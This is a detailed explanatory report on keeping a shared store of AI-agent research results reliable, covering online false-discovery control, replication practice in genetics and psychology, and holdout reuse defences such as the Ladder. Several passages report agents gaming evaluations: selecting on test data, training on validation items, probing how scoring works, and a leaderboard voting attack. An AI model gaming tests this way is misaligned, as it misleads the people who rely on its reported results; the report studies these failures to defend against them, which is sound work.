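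LORD, the method Sargsyan built into a system for AI scientists, starts with a small budget and uses part of it on each test. The amount used sets the p-value threshold for that test. Each accepted result adds to the budget and loosens the thresholds for later tests, especially the next one, while a run of failures tightens them. Sargsyan's example has five ideas for improving a classifier, a 5% limit on false discoveries and a starting budget of 0.005.

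| Idea | p-value | Threshold | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tune a curved decision boundary | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | Yes |
| Rescale the inputs | 0.04784 | 0.00247 | No |
| Adjust the penalty for complexity | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | Yes |
| Try a polynomial boundary | 0.32467 | 0.00290 | No |
| Use fewer inputs | 0.13846 | 0.00093 | No |

The second idea would have passed an ordinary 5% test. It failed here even though the first success had raised its threshold about ninefold.

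Sargsyan compared LORD with a fixed 5% threshold in a simulation of 2,000 hypotheses, 200 of them true. LORD reduced the share of accepted results that were false from 41% to 1.1%, but it also reduced power from 64% to 29%. It accepted about 90 fewer false results than the fixed threshold and about 70 fewer true ones. Its false discovery rate was well below the 5% limit, so a less strict method could probably have kept more of the true results.

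LORD with these settings would have about a 0.2% chance of accepting any of the 10,000 false hypotheses. But after that many failures in a row, the next claim would need a p-value of about 0.00000002. Reaching it with 80% power takes roughly five times as much data as an ordinary 5% test, and an agent that tests prompts can usually collect that much.

When agents share a budget, each agent's submissions affect the others' thresholds. An agent that submits many claims that are unlikely to be true makes it harder for others to get true results accepted. An agent could also submit obvious truths to earn budget for a doubtful claim, which would improve the store's false discovery rate without making its interesting results more reliable. Giving each agent its own budget would prevent this interference, but anyone who could open new accounts would get a new budget with each one. Separate budgets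 for each research topic, with a limit on submissions and a review that excludes trivial claims, seem more practical.

The budget also has to include failed tests. If agents could test privately and submit only their successes, the store would receive only small p-values and relax its thresholds when it should tighten them. Sargsyan's software prevents this within one system by updating the budget whenever an agent runs a test through it. A shared store would need similar control over the final test of each claim.

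LORD's guarantee assumes that each test of a false claim is independent of the others. Sargsyan gives every hypothesis its own portion of the validation data, so each one soon has very little. Some methods based on e-values don't require independence, so they may suit a store whose agents share data. POPPER already produces e-values, but Huang and colleagues leave control of the false discovery rate to future work.

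No budget can make up for invalid p-values. When Sargsyan tested five ideas for the classifier on real data with the flawed t-test, three had p-values below 0.0001 and passed LORD's thresholds. With a valid test on separate data, the lowest of the five p-values was 0.125, and none passed.

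## Replication as a condition of acceptance: human genetics and a four-laboratory study

For two decades, human geneticists have run studies that can each test a million places in the genome. To handle so many tests, they adopted a very strict threshold for statistical significance and usually accepted an effect only after a second study had also found it. Their findings became much more reliable. Four laboratories later set out to show that careful methods could make findings in psychology more reliable too, but the journal retracted their paper.

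### Candidate genes

When reading DNA was expensive, researchers tested a few *candidate genes* that they had biological reasons to suspect. They compared how common a *variant* (one version of a piece of DNA) was in patients and in healthy people. *A comprehensive review of genetic association studies* (Hirschhorn and colleagues, 2002) counted more than 600 reported links between common variants and diseases. Only six of the 166 links that researchers had studied at least three times held up consistently, which *Genetics in psychiatry* defines as success in at least 75% of the follow-up studies.

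Yet well over half of the other 160 links had been replicated at least once. Luck alone can't explain this, since a false link tested three times independently at the 5% level has only a 14% chance of producing any success. Some of the links were real, and when researchers later pooled the follow-up studies of 25 links, they found support for eight, mostly with small effects. But failures were hard to publish, and some teams counted loose matches as successes. For example, one study linked the gene DTNBP1 to schizophrenia in Irish families, and others reported confirming the link elsewhere in Europe, but the studies implicated different versions of the gene.

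Research on depression shows how much work can build up on false results. *The Genetics of Major Depression* reports that by 2013 researchers had tested almost 200 genes. Pooled analyses existed for 26 of them, and seven of those had at least one significant result. *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (Border et al., 2019) then reported a preregistered test of the 18 most-studied genes, using samples of up to 443,264 people. It found no clear evidence for any of the well-known variants. As a group, the 18 genes were no more associated with depression than other genes were.

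The earlier studies had been far too small. In the largest genome-wide study of depression available to Border and colleagues, the strongest variant raised the odds of the illness by only 4.4%. Detecting an effect of that size with 80% power takes about 34,100 people, even at the ordinary 5% significance level. In a review covering 2000 to 2009, the median study of how genes and environment interact had 345 people. A study that size has about a 6% chance of detecting the variant, and a variant with no effect has a 5% chance of appearing significant, so a significant result would be almost no evidence of a real effect. In the same review, 96% of new findings were significant, compared with 27% of replication attempts. The failed attempts had larger samples than the successful ones.

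Researchers often responded to a failed replication by changing the hypothesis. Caspi and colleagues reported that a variant of the serotonin transporter gene, SLC6A4, made people more vulnerable to stressful events. Other researchers cited that paper more than 8,000 times, and many began looking for interactions with the environment in genes whose direct effects had not replicated. A later analysis of 38,802 people did not support the original interaction. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a review from June 2026, still includes new studies of this kind, although it describes large, reliable interactions with a single common variant as unlikely.

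### What the geneticists changed

Cheaper technology made it possible to test hundreds of thousands of variants at once, in a *genome-wide association study*. In 2007 a working group of two US research institutes set out how to confirm such findings, in *Replicating genotype–phenotype associations* (2007). Its main criteria for a successful replication were:

- The second study should use independent data, with a sample large enough to tell the proposed effect from no effect.
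- It should test the same variant, or one that people almost always inherit with it, against the same or a very similar trait.
- The effect should have the same direction and a similar size.
- Where possible, combining both studies should give a smaller p-value than the first study alone.

The DTNBP1 studies would have failed the second criterion. The working group also asked researchers to disclose every replication attempt they knew of, including failures. But the guidelines allow researchers to publish a first report without replication if they present the result as preliminary, and recommend releasing the complete results.

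The guidelines set no universal threshold for significance, but geneticists soon settled on a p-value below 5 in 100 million. This is the usual 0.05 divided by a million, roughly the number of independent tests among common variants. A replication can use a much more lenient threshold because, as Turkheimer explains in *Statistical and Structural Replication*, the strict first stage leaves only a few hypotheses to test.

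Meanwhile, the samples in genome-wide studies grew. According to *Examining the current standards for genetic discovery and replication* (Huffman, 2018), the first such study, in 2005, had 96 patients and 50 healthy people. A landmark study in 2007 had 14,000 patients, and by 2018 one study had more than a million participants.

### How later findings held up

In 2008, *Is Replication the Gold Standard for Validating Genome-Wide Association Findings?* predicted, too pessimistically, that genome-wide results would also be very difficult to replicate. *Genomic data in the All of Us Research Program* cites an early test in a single biobank (a collection of DNA linked to health records), which replicated 66% of the associations it had enough power to detect. Later tests in several biobanks replicated 76% to 85%. Even for depression, one large study replicated most of the genome-wide findings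 of an earlier one, according to an exchange that Turkheimer recounts.

These rates don't directly measure the share of findings that are true. The biobank tests covered associations that researchers considered suitable for replication, and a replication can miss a real association if a health record contains the wrong diagnosis. When Bastarache, Peterson and colleagues deliberately corrupted the data to test how much its quality matters, the replication rate fell sharply, according to Vanderbilt University's medical centre (VUMC, 2023). A shared store could likewise give each agent several known effects to replicate, as positive controls, before an uncertain one.

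### What the GWAS Catalog admits

The GWAS Catalog is the main shared store of results from genome-wide association studies (GWAS). In July 2024 it held 625,113 associations from 6,921 publications (Cerezo, Sollis and colleagues, 2024, *The NHGRI-EBI GWAS Catalog*). AI agents can already query it through its MCP server, a standard interface between AI models and outside data.

NHGRI's catalog of genome-wide association studies does not require replication for entry. The 2010 rules, in *A Catalog of Genome-Wide Association Studies*, require a study to have tested at least 100,000 variants and an association to have a p-value below about 1 in 100,000. If a study has no replication stage, the curators record the significant results from its only stage. They exclude studies that tested only candidate genes. Both thresholds still applied in 2024. Software finds about 40 candidate papers a week,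 of which about 15 qualify. In 2018, at least two curators had to agree on each one, according to *Scaling up data curation using deep learning*.

The Catalog's p-value threshold is 200 times more lenient than the genome-wide standard. If a trait had no genetic influences, about ten of a million independent variants would still pass. An association in the Catalog is therefore not necessarily established, and careful users filter the entries. The All of Us researchers, for example, used only those that met the genome-wide standard. An agent can do the same, because the Catalog lists a p-value beside each entry.

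The rule about the number of variants is the more useful part of this gate. A genome-wide study tests everything its technology covers, so readers know roughly how many tests the researchers ran for each trait. Readers of a paper on one candidate gene can't know this, because the researchers may have tested 20 others. The Catalog also stores more than 85,000 complete sets of results, covering every variant whatever its p-value, so readers can see which variants missed significance and apply their own threshold.

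Strict formatting does not seem to have deterred researchers. Monthly submissions rose by 33% after the Catalog introduced a standard file format with required fields, although other causes may have contributed. A shared store for agents could adopt these rules with little effort by refusing results submitted without the full list of tests.

### Which change mattered most

Geneticists adopted the threshold, the larger samples and replication at about the same time, so no comparison isolates the effect of each. But the threshold and larger samples probably account for most of the reduction in false positives due to chance. Among a million variants unrelated to a trait, about 50,000 would pass a test at the 5% level, and about 2,500 of those would also pass one replication at the same level. With a threshold of 5 in 100 million, a study of those million variants would have only about a 5% chance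 of producing any false positives. Matching that threshold would take between five and six successive tests at the 5% level.

A strict threshold is useless in small samples because almost nothing passes it. But the extra data it needs are modest compared with the errors it prevents. Making the threshold a million times stricter, to the genome-wide level, raises the sample needed to detect the strongest depression variant about fivefold, from 34,100 people to about 170,000.

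Replication also helps with false positives that aren't due to chance. The 2007 working group warned that a tiny p-value can result from genotyping errors that differ between patients and healthy people. Differences in ancestry between the groups can have the same effect. A larger sample makes the false association more statistically significant. According to slides published by the Obama White House (2014), any process that extracts interesting results from large datasets also collects biases and artefacts. A second cohort with its own recruitment and laboratory can expose such an error, provided it doesn't share the flaw.

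The candidate-gene period is the best evidence that replication alone is not enough. Researchers ran replications constantly, but with small samples and flexible definitions of success, and false results survived for years.

### Does genetics still need a second study?

Huffman questions whether very large studies still need separate replication, and compares two that used the same exercise tests from UK Biobank, a British research database. Verweij and colleagues analysed all 58,818 of their participants together. Ramirez and colleagues split theirs into about 40,000 for discovery and 27,000 for replication. Only half of the regions that reached the genome-wide threshold in Ramirez's combined data had also reached it in the discovery group. Many had missed even the looser threshold for testing in the replication group. Some of these missed regions were probably real, since Verweij's team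 also found them and an independent study had already linked them to resting heart rate.

Splitting a sample reduces power. A variant with an 80% chance of passing in all 67,000 people would have only about a 28% chance in the first 40,000. The loss is smaller, but still present, with less strict thresholds. Suppose two studies of equal size each have 80% power at the 5% level, and a claim is accepted only if both find an effect in the same direction. Then 64% of true claims and 0.125% of false ones would pass. With a single test on the combined data, set to pass the same share of false claims, 77% of true claims would pass.

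Huffman also points out that splitting one dataset gives less protection than a separate study, because the same people collected and processed both halves. Huffman concludes that researchers no longer always need strict replication to publish findings about common variants. While they wait for new cohorts, they could rely partly on other evidence, such as whether the variant affects a relevant gene. Huffman recommends more caution with rare variants, to avoid repeating the mistakes of the candidate-gene period. Requiring replication can also keep out good work on populations or measurements for which no second cohort exists.

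This argument depends on knowing how many tests the first study ran. In genetics, the technology largely determines that number, but in an agent's search the number is often unknown, so the claim needs a separate test on new data. If the full list of tests is known and luck is the only concern, one large test makes better use of the same data than two separate ones.

How strict a standard should be depends on the consequences of a false lead. Simply Statistics' *Lowering the GWAS threshold would save millions of dollars* (2017) argues that the genetics threshold is too conservative and suggests allowing a false discovery rate of 5%, 10% or even 25%. Like CONFIRM's lowest standard, this could suit agents looking for ideas but not agents about to spend a large budget. A grading scheme from Ioannidis, Boffetta and colleagues could serve both. Their *Assessment of cumulative evidence on genetic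 associations* grades each association on the amount of evidence, the extent of replication and the protection from bias, then combines the grades into a rating of "strong", "moderate" or "weak".

### What one replication does to 1,000 hypotheses

When the agents in the earlier example searched until something passed, 80 true results and 486 false ones entered the store, so only 14% were true. If the store required one replication on new data, with 80% power and a 5% chance that a false result passes, 64 true results and about 24 false ones would remain, so 72% would be true.

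| First study | Replication | True results left | False results left | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One planned test | One planned test, 80% power | 64 | 2 | 97% |
| Search until something passes | One planned test, 80% power | 64 | 24 | 72% |
| Search until something passes | One planned test, 20% power | 16 | 24 | 40% |
| Search until something passes | Another search | 64 | 262 | 20% |

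The replication has to follow a fixed plan. If the second agent searches as freely as the first, the share of results that are true rises only from 14% to 20%. Preregistering the first study as well raises the share after replication from 72% to 97% and reduces the number of results the store has to replicate from 566 to 125.

Requiring the second effect to point in the same direction as the first takes no extra data. With an ordinary two-sided test, this requirement halves the number of false results that pass, from 24 to 12, and raises the share of passing results that are true to 84%.

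The replication fails to confirm 16 true findings, a fifth of those that passed the first test. Raising its power to 95% would reduce that number to four but require about 1.7 times as much data. All of these figures assume that the two studies' errors are independent.

### Why first estimates run high

The effect size in a first study is a poor guide to how large the replication should be. An effect has to look large to pass the test, so the estimates that pass are too high on average. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*.

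For the prompting technique that really raises accuracy from 70% to 73%, a gain measured with two sets of 500 questions must be at least 5.6 percentage points to be significant, almost twice the true gain. The significant gains average about seven points. Agents that see only the successful tests will therefore expect more than double the real improvement, even if every agent ran one honest test.

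An agent planning a replication might reasonably assume that the true gain is seven points and calculate that 80% power requires about 600 questions in each set. The true gain is smaller and requires about 3,500. With 600, the replication has only 21% power, so it will miss the gain about four times in five, and the store will then wrongly record doubt about a real effect.

The problem is worst in studies with the least statistical power. In a depression study of 345 people, a variant as strong as the strongest one known would reach significance only if its estimated effect were about seven times its true effect. About a fifth of the significant results for such a variant would have the wrong sign.

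*Genome-Wide Association Studies* recommends larger samples for replications for this reason. The required sample grows with the square of the overstatement, so if the true effect is half the first estimate, the replication needs four times as much data. The replications of 274 claims in the SCORE project had a median power of 99.6% to detect the original effect, according to *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), but a study of that size would have only about 64% power if the true effect were half as large. Some of the claims that failed to replicate could therefore be real, with smaller effects than the original papers reported.

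A store should base the size of a replication on the smallest effect that would matter to the agents relying on it. If a one-point gain in accuracy isn't worth using, the replication doesn't need to detect it. This also prevents an agent from reducing the size of the replication by reporting an inflated effect.

### The four-laboratory study

Protzko and colleagues published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* in *Nature Human Behaviour* on 9 November 2023. The six-year project involved laboratories at UC Santa Barbara, UC Berkeley, Stanford and the University of Virginia. Each laboratory ran pilot studies on its usual topics to find promising effects, then tested those effects in confirmatory studies with large samples. The laboratories also replicated one another's findings. The project covered 16 new findings.

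The paper reported a replication rate of 86%. Other analyses had found rates of 30% to 70%, according to a *Science* news story copied in *Scientific rigor proponents retract paper on benefits of scientific rigor*. Protzko and colleagues attributed their high rate to preregistration, large samples, confirmatory tests and open methods. One of the researchers told UC Santa Barbara that the study was "an existence proof" that scientists could discover new findings and replicate them at a very high level.

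Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer objected within two weeks, according to *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023). The project had no comparison group of laboratories working without these practices, so it could not show that the practices caused the high rate. In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, they add that the project had originally planned to study whether effects decline merely because scientists investigate them, not replicability. Protzko and colleagues had also not preregistered the replicability analyses, although the paper said they had. In *of course its preregistered just give me a sec*, Jessica Hullman (2023) also notes their objection that the paper's measure of replicability differed from earlier definitions in three ways. This makes the comparison with 30% to 70% unreliable.

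The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, after an investigation of more than seven months. The retraction notice cited the missing preregistration, misstated hypotheses, incomplete reporting and "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data". Hullman, a reviewer in the investigation, reports in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024) finding only a handful of the preregistrations that the paper said existed for its pilot studies. The paper also switched between the pilot effects and the confirmed effects when describing its "original discoveries".

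In a response quoted by Hill (2024), in *Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted due to lack of it*, the researchers wrote, "We are embarrassed by our elementary errors." They planned to submit a revised paper. In a comment on Hullman's post, one of the critics rejected this account of the errors, arguing that the paper had obscured the study's original purpose and left out or played down results that did not fit its conclusion.

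Pilot studies could have raised the replication rate by themselves. In the 1,000-hypothesis example with honest tests, 53% of results that pass one test also pass a second, and 77% of those that pass two also pass a third. The rate rises because the earlier tests have removed most of the false claims. Without a record of how many effects the laboratories tried and dropped, nobody can tell how much of the 86% came from this screening.

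Screening would be a good reason for a high replication rate in a shared store, since a gate is meant to remove false claims. The more serious problem is that the researchers chose the outcome measure after seeing the data, so 86% may be the most favorable of several possible figures. The retraction does not show that the 16 effects are false, but the paper can't be used to decide which practices a store should adopt or to predict the replication rate they would produce.

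Two peer reviewers, Tal Yarkoni and Malte Elson, pointed out before publication that details about the pilots were missing. The journal published the paper anyway, then took ten months to retract it. A program that compared the claimed preregistrations with the files in the registry could have found the missing ones on the day of submission.

Agents allow the comparison that the four laboratories lacked. A store could give the same 200 research ideas to copies of one agent, randomly assigning half the copies to work with preregistration and half without. It would then replicate every claim from both groups on new data, including those the agents dropped after a pilot. The store would have to preregister its own definition of a successful replication before the first run.

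## Held-out data that many agents reuse

To replicate a genetic association, researchers usually have to recruit a second group of people. In machine learning, they can test the final model on data held out from the search. This requires no new training run, and scoring a finished model on 1,000 stored items often takes seconds, so a held-out test needs less time and compute than any other replication in machine learning. It checks less than a second study would, because the held-out items come from the same source as the rest of the data and share any errors in the labels.

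Held-out data also become a less reliable test as agents reuse them. An agent learns something about the held-out items from each score, and if it uses the score to choose its next experiment, it starts fitting its models to those items. After enough rounds, a high score may reflect the particular items more than the quality of the model.

### How guesses reach a high score

Suppose 100 agents each submit a classifier that only guesses, and the store scores them on 1,000 items, half labelled "yes" and half "no". Every classifier has a true accuracy of 50%, but chance typically moves a score by about 1.6 percentage points. The best of the 100 will score about 54%.

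If no agent saw a score before submitting, the submissions are *independent*, and the problem is ordinary multiple testing. The store can count the submissions and raise its threshold. A single guesser has a 5% chance of scoring above about 52.6%. With 100 guessers, a threshold of about 55.2% gives about a 5% chance that at least one of them passes.

Counting submissions is not enough when they are *adaptive*, meaning that later ones use the scores of earlier ones. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack in which an agent submits many sets of random guesses, keeps those that scored at least 50%, and submits their majority vote on each item. Each set it kept is right slightly more often than wrong on these particular items, and the vote combines these small advantages into a higher score.

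| Random guesses submitted | Best single guess | Majority vote of the guesses kept |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 96% |

On new items, all of these classifiers would still be right half the time.

Honest work can have a similar effect. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. As a seemingly sensible precaution, the analyst selected attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out records, although no classifier could average better than 50% on new records.

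If agents using a shared store can read one another's scores, submissions can be adaptive even if each agent makes only one. The hundredth agent can base its submission on the previous 99 scores.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is to put a program between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst can study the training data freely. When the analyst asks a question, such as how accurate a classifier is, the program takes these steps:

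1. It computes the answer on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training answer. The analyst learns only that the held-out data roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added, and deducts one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold, which hides the influence of any single held-out record and makes it hard to fit a model to those records. In the simulation, this removed the false 63% accuracy. When the researchers made 20 of the attributes truly predictive, the analyst still found a good classifier.

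The main drawback is imprecision. The simulation used a threshold of four percentage points, so an answer could be wrong by about that much without the program correcting it. Answers that imprecise would be of little use to an agent looking for one-point improvements.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for the public leaderboards of machine learning contests, where entrants submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores. It works as follows:

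1. The program scores a new submission on the hidden labels.
2. If the score beats the best so far by more than a set margin, the program publishes it, rounded to a multiple of that margin. It becomes the new best.
3. Otherwise the program shows the old best score again.

A team whose submission fails can't tell whether it narrowly missed or did very badly, so it learns little that would help with the next attempt. The voting attack also stalls, because each successful guess makes the next success less likely. Blum and Hardt tested a version of the attack adapted to the Ladder on 4,000 hidden labels. The Ladder's score stayed within the range that luck alone would produce, while an ordinary leaderboard's score moved far from the true value under the original attack.

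*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses a stricter version for AI agents. This version returns only "improved" or "not improved", and closes after a fixed number of submissions or improvements.

### How many questions each method permits

On an ordinary leaderboard, the error an attacker can cause grows with the square root of the ratio of submissions to held-out items. The scores become meaningless once there are about as many submissions as items. With the Ladder algorithm, the number of submissions allowed at a given accuracy can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, so doubling the set roughly squares that number.

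The reusable holdout also permits exponentially many questions, but only if few of them expose overfitting. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses the reusable holdout can handle grows at most with the square of the number of held-out items.

These are growth rates, and the actual numbers differ enormously. The table applies the published bounds to the target of keeping errors within ten percentage points, with 95% probability, over 1,000 submissions.

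| Method | Held-out items needed |
|---|---|
| Independent submissions, all scores shown | about 530 |
| One-bit Ladder, at most 10 improvements | about 2,800 |
| Original Ladder, rounded scores | about 43,000 |
| Reusable holdout, budget of 10 | about 17 million |

The reusable holdout guarantees the accuracy of every answer, while the two Ladders guarantee only that of the best result so far. All of the bounds assume a worst-case analyst. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and their simulation worked with 10,000 held-out records. Still, a store that reports only whether a claim passed can work with far less data.

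The Ladder's guarantee weakens if one team can open many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so 100 agents with a separate Ladder each could need about 100 times as much data as one agent. A store can avoid this by running one Ladder for all agents on a given question, with a single best result that every agent has to beat.

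### ImageNet and Kaggle: less harm than feared

Human researchers reused test sets for years with surprisingly little damage. In 2019, Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two heavily used collections of labelled images. According to Bertran and colleagues, accuracy dropped noticeably on the new images, but models that scored higher on the old tests largely scored higher on the new ones too. This suggests that overfitting to the old tests was not the main cause of the drop.

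Another 2019 study, by Roelofs and colleagues, covered more than 100 contests on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions. Kaggle ranks entries on a public leaderboard during a contest, then ranks them again on separate data at the end. The study compared the two rankings and found little sign of substantial overfitting in most contests. Blum and Hardt had earlier found the same in one Kaggle contest with 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams. When they recomputed its results with the Ladder, the top ten changed only slightly.

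Blum and Hardt suggest this is because someone who uses the test only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old one is in effect following the Ladder's rules. Other researchers note that the competing models often make similar predictions, so there are fewer distinct attempts than submissions.

The ImageNet result also suggests that claims in a store should be worded as comparisons. A claim that one method beats another is more likely to hold on a new test set than a claim that a method scores exactly 80%.

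### What changes when agents do the searching

Agents can search on a much larger scale than human teams. The 200 Kaggle teams made fewer than 2,000 submissions in total, while Prime Intellect's two coding agents made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. Some agents also select on test data whenever they can see it, as Luo and colleagues found in 2025 with The AI Scientist v2.

Bertran and colleagues tested whether this reuse leads to overfitting. They ran Claude Opus agents on eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. The agents searched for up to several hundred rounds and saw only a score on hidden validation data after each. Their results improved almost as much on a further held-out set that never influenced the search. When the agents received feedback from the one-bit Ladder instead of the score, they did as well or slightly better on this held-out set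 in all eight tasks.

The results changed when the researchers gave the agents the validation data itself and told them to "maximize validation accuracy at all costs". For several tasks, they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels to reward memorising. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better, in relative terms, than the held-out result. The agents had often trained directly on the validation items.

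Bertran and colleagues detected this overfitting without looking at the held-out set. They condensed each strategy into a prompt of at most 128 tokens (word fragments) and gave it to a fresh agent with only the training data. The agent could usually reproduce a real improvement, because a phrase naming the architecture and optimizer is enough to rebuild it. An advantage that came from memorised items did not fit into the prompt. The test flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and 6 of the other 64.

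So repeated scoring seems less dangerous than access to the data, at least for searches of this length. But the smallest validation sets here had 5,000 items, so the study did not test thousands of rounds against a set as small as the 500 problems on which AgentRxiv's laboratories developed their methods.

### AutoScientists and autoresearch

AutoScientists, the agent team with a shared log and a "champion" model, is a working system in which held-out data can become less reliable with reuse. Gao and colleagues built the gate for new champions to prevent what they call *champion pollution*, in which one lucky result distorts every later comparison.

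A gain passes the gate at once if it is more than twice the noise, measured as the standard deviation between runs of identical code with different random seeds. Smaller gains need a second run with a new seed.

Even with this second run, a change that does nothing has about a one-in-four chance of passing if the champion's recorded score equals its true average, because it has an even chance of beating that score each time. After a lucky acceptance, the recorded score is too high and the test becomes stricter. If the score is one standard deviation too high, only about 3% of useless changes pass, but many small real gains fail as well. Running both the champion and the challenger on several new seeds would avoid both problems.

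Gao and colleagues compared the system with *autoresearch*, a single-agent loop that Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. The agent edits a program that trains a small language model, runs it for five minutes, and keeps or discards the change. The score is the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better.

| Search | AutoScientists | autoresearch |
|---|---|---|
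| Experiments needed to reach about 0.978 from the original code | 34 | 65 |
| Changes accepted when starting from a champion at 0.9777 | 7 of 93 | 0 of 100 |
| Best score from that champion | 0.9730 | no improvement |

In three runs from the original code, AutoScientists accepted about 10% of experiments. One of those runs had seven accepted changes. Three of the seven improved the result by less than one standard deviation of the noise, so some of those improvements may not be real. One of the seven appears to be a new measurement of the starting champion, not a change to the program.

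The difference between the systems also depends on when the search stops. In longer runs from the original code, autoresearch reached 0.9773 after 83 experiments and AutoScientists reached 0.9777 after 71, which is a tie given the noise. Autoresearch kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values, so the zero in the table does not show that it had a better gate.

Both systems measured every experiment on the same held-out text. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it development data. The text has about 21 million tokens, so a few hundred queries probably caused little overfitting, but only a test on fresh text could confirm this.

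In biology, the AutoScientists researchers tested whether an improvement found on one experiment carried over to others. The system started from Kermut, a method that predicts how mutations affect proteins, and improved it using a single experiment on how the coronavirus spike protein binds to human cells. On that experiment, the correlation between predicted and measured effects rose from 0.747 to 0.840. The researchers then froze the method and applied it to all 217 experiments in the ProteinGym benchmark, where the average correlation rose from 0.657 to 0.700.

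The average gain was therefore less than half the gain on the development experiment, but it held across three ways of splitting the data. The frozen method did not improve the average squared error, so it ranks mutations better without predicting the size of their effects more accurately. This result is much stronger evidence than another high score on the spike protein would have been. A store could require a similar test before it labels a general method "established".

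### Rules for a shared test set

The store should fix the number of queries and improvements before the first submission, and count them across all agents. With 5,000 items, 50 queries and at most seven improvements, Bertran and colleagues' general bound keeps the error within 2.4 points for the first accepted model and 4.7 for the seventh, with 95% confidence for all accepted models together. In their classification experiments, validation and held-out accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points.

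Agents should use these queries only for final claims and rely on their own validation data while searching. Larger validation sets leave fewer evaluations for exploring new candidates. In *RoboPhD* (2026), a search method called GEPA was limited to 1,500 evaluations in total. It could explore only about seven candidates with 200 validation examples, and about 13 with 100. The smaller set gave better final test scores in all eight comparisons, despite the greater risk of overfitting. A separate hidden test at the end lets agents take that risk without adding misleading results to the store.

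**The store should return only pass or fail.** The experiments with the one-bit Ladder suggest that agents lose little without exact scores. The store can publish the scores when it retires the test set. A pass should also require a clear margin, so that many tiny lucky gains cannot add up.

Once the budget runs out, the store should release the old items as training data and draw new ones. New brain scans or human cohorts are difficult to obtain, but agents can often generate or collect new test items for machine learning at modest cost. The store should then score earlier winners on the new set. With 5,000 items in each set and accuracy around 80%, it could reliably detect a drop in accuracy of a little over two percentage points.

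Scores may drop because the new items are harder, as the ImageNet case suggests, rather than because the old set was overused. The store should therefore score a few models that never used the old set on both sets. If the winners' scores drop further than those models' scores, the winners' earlier scores were probably inflated.

**Held-out data should be stored where agents can't reach them.** Autoresearch tells the agent not to change the evaluation code, but AI Engineer's *Autoresearch and Automated Experimentation* notes that an instruction does not show that access controls enforce the rule. The evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that agents had tried to find out how an evaluation was scored. In their main experiments, Bertran and colleagues kept the validation items out of the agents' workspace and used a separate program to return the results.

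Information can also leak between runs. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a run that read another agent's unfinished solution through a shared version-control database. Persistent memory and account settings can also carry information between runs, so the store should check these channels after every run. The store also has to run submitted models on the hidden items, and a submitted program could copy them. The program should therefore have no network connection and no way to save files, and only the store's own software should send the result back.

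## Independent reruns by AI agents

A held-out test measures how well a finished model performs, but not whether the program that produced it does what the report describes. To check that, someone has to repeat the work. Agents can now do much of this, from rerunning old code to rebuilding an experiment from its written description. But their agreement with the original result is weak evidence if they saw that result first or made the same mistakes.

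### Running the original code again

Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, used a language model to check 4,452 replication packages, the code and data accompanying articles in five leading economics journals. The workflow repeated the calculations and compared the results with the published figures. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78%).

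A discrepancy in an appendix is enough for an article to count towards the 78%, and some discrepancies may arise because the model misunderstood the code, so the figure doesn't mean that 78% of the articles are wrong. A smaller project by people gives a better idea of how many such problems matter. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 67 teams that checked 64 articles published in that journal in 2024 and 2025. The teams found a coding error or reporting inconsistency in about 63% of the articles. Most of these articles had only minor problems, but 40.5% of them, or about a quarter of all the articles checked, had at least one that could affect an estimate, its significance or its interpretation. If 40.5% of the 3,460 flagged economics articles had such a problem, that would be about 1,400 articles, but this is only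 a rough guide because the two projects counted different kinds of problem.

The psychology teams had much more success when they started from the authors' final dataset than from the raw data.

| Starting point | Fully reproducible | Partly reproducible | Not reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final dataset | 58.2% | 32.8% | 9.0% |
| Raw data | 28.4% | 34.3% | 37.3% |

Between these two points, researchers exclude participants, construct variables and assemble the sample. Fewer than half of the articles came with complete raw data or complete cleaning scripts, and fewer than half of the preregistrations specified how the researchers would clean the data. Researchers departed from their plans in 42 of 50 preregistered articles, and in 17 of those 42 they disclosed none of the departures.

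An agent could p-hack by choosing which cases to exclude, then submit a final dataset from which anyone can reproduce its result exactly. A shared store should therefore start every rerun from the raw data. This requirement is easier for agents to meet than for people, because the environment that runs their code can save every step.

Incomplete materials also limit automated reruns. The workflow in *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) reproduced 87% of 92 political science studies from start to finish, and failed on the others because their replication materials were incomplete. People had already verified at least one coefficient in 67 of the studies, so the sample was relatively easy.

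Results can also pass re-execution and still be fragile. In 963 of 1,908 economics articles, Schwartz and colleagues found that removing a single unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. This figure overstates the problem, because an estimate close to zero can change by that much without affecting the article's conclusion. Software can run the test automatically, so a store could easily add it to each re-execution.

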